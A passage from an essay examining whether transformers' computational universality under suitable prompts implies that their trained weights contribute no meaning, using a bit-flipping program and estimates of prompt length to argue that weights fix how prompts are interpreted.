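These proofs allow prompt vectors that aren't in the embedding table. A chatbot's prompt consists of tokens, whose vectors come from that table, and there may be no sequence of tokens with the same effect as Petrov's or Hsu and Lai's vectors.

Even when a suitable prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Hsu and Lai tried to train prompts for their fully random networks instead of calculating them. The training produced nothing useful, probably because the numbers involved were too large for the training method.

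The model also needs enough memory and time. A model that always picks the most probable token and reads only a limited length of text can be in only a finite number of states, so *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) gave its model an external memory, and Lewandowski and colleagues rely on a string that can grow without limit. Qiu and colleagues need the record of steps because, whatever its prompt, a transformer that answers at once can't do even some simple tasks for inputs of every length, such as telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

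A short prompt also can't select every function, whatever the weights are. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits of information. Specifying an arbitrary function that answers yes or no to every 20-bit string takes about a million bits, one for each string. Some of these functions therefore need a prompt of more than 60,000 tokens.

For questions about meaning, the most important limit of Lewandowski and colleagues' proof is that Llama 4 receives both the program and the data in a special code with 249 symbols. They infer that when a model fails at a task, we can in principle blame the prompt, since a prompt exists for any computable behaviour. But a film review in ordinary English isn't in the proof's code, so the result doesn't guarantee that some prompt would make Llama 4 treat the English word "negative" as praise wherever it occurs. The result doesn't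 rule this out either, and the experiments with swapped labels remain the better evidence.

### The same program on two machines

If we ignore these limits and assume that a network can compute anything with the right prompt, its weights might seem to mean nothing, because the prompt determines what the network does. The same argument would apply to a universal computer, which can run any program, so we can test it there.

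This program, which uses instructions like those of Qiu and colleagues, acts on a single bit:

1. If the bit is 1, go to step 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Stop.
4. Write 0.
5. Stop.

It turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Now imagine a second transformer whose weights are the same except that they reverse the two writing instructions, so that the tokens for "write 1" make it write 0 and the other way round. We give both transformers the same prompt:

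| Bit at the start | Result on the first transformer | Result on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first transformer flips the bit and the second leaves it unchanged. The second can still compute every computable function, because we can swap the two instructions in the prompt. The two transformers can compute the same functions but differ in which prompt produces which function, much as "I" and "you" can refer to the same people by different rules.

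Universality therefore doesn't show that the weights contribute nothing. A prompt is a program only because fixed rules determine what each instruction does, and in a transformer those rules are in the weights.

Someone could accept this and still think the weights contribute very little. A laptop's processor has fixed rules for adding and copying numbers, but none of them is about chess, even when the laptop runs a chess program. If a network's weights were like a processor, the network would treat every word as a variable with no meaning until the prompt supplied one.

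This objection fits the transformer that Qiu and colleagues designed, but not a trained language model. We can ask Llama whether water puts out fires without first giving it a program that explains what water is. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the difference that training makes as *programmability*, or how easy it is to find a prompt that gets the behaviour we want. Their random networks can compute as much as Llama 4 can, but only through a code that the researchers had to train. Llama 4 responds to English because it was trained on a lot of English text. A trained model is more like a laptop with a chess program and an encyclopedia installed than a bare processor.

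Defenders of the argument can also reply that any universal machine can imitate any other if its program includes a full description of the other machine. An untrained network could therefore imitate Llama 70B, given a long enough prompt, and would then handle "water" exactly as Llama does.

Llama 70B has 70 billion weights, which at 16 bits each come to about 1.1 trillion bits. At 17 bits per token, a prompt containing them all would be about 66 billion tokens long, or 66,000 times a context window of a million tokens. Compression might make the prompt much shorter, but it would still have to contain whatever Llama learned about water in training, and it would have to stay in place from one conversation to the next. The counterpart of Kaplan's character would then include both the untrained weights and the description of Llama, and only the rest of the text would serve as context.
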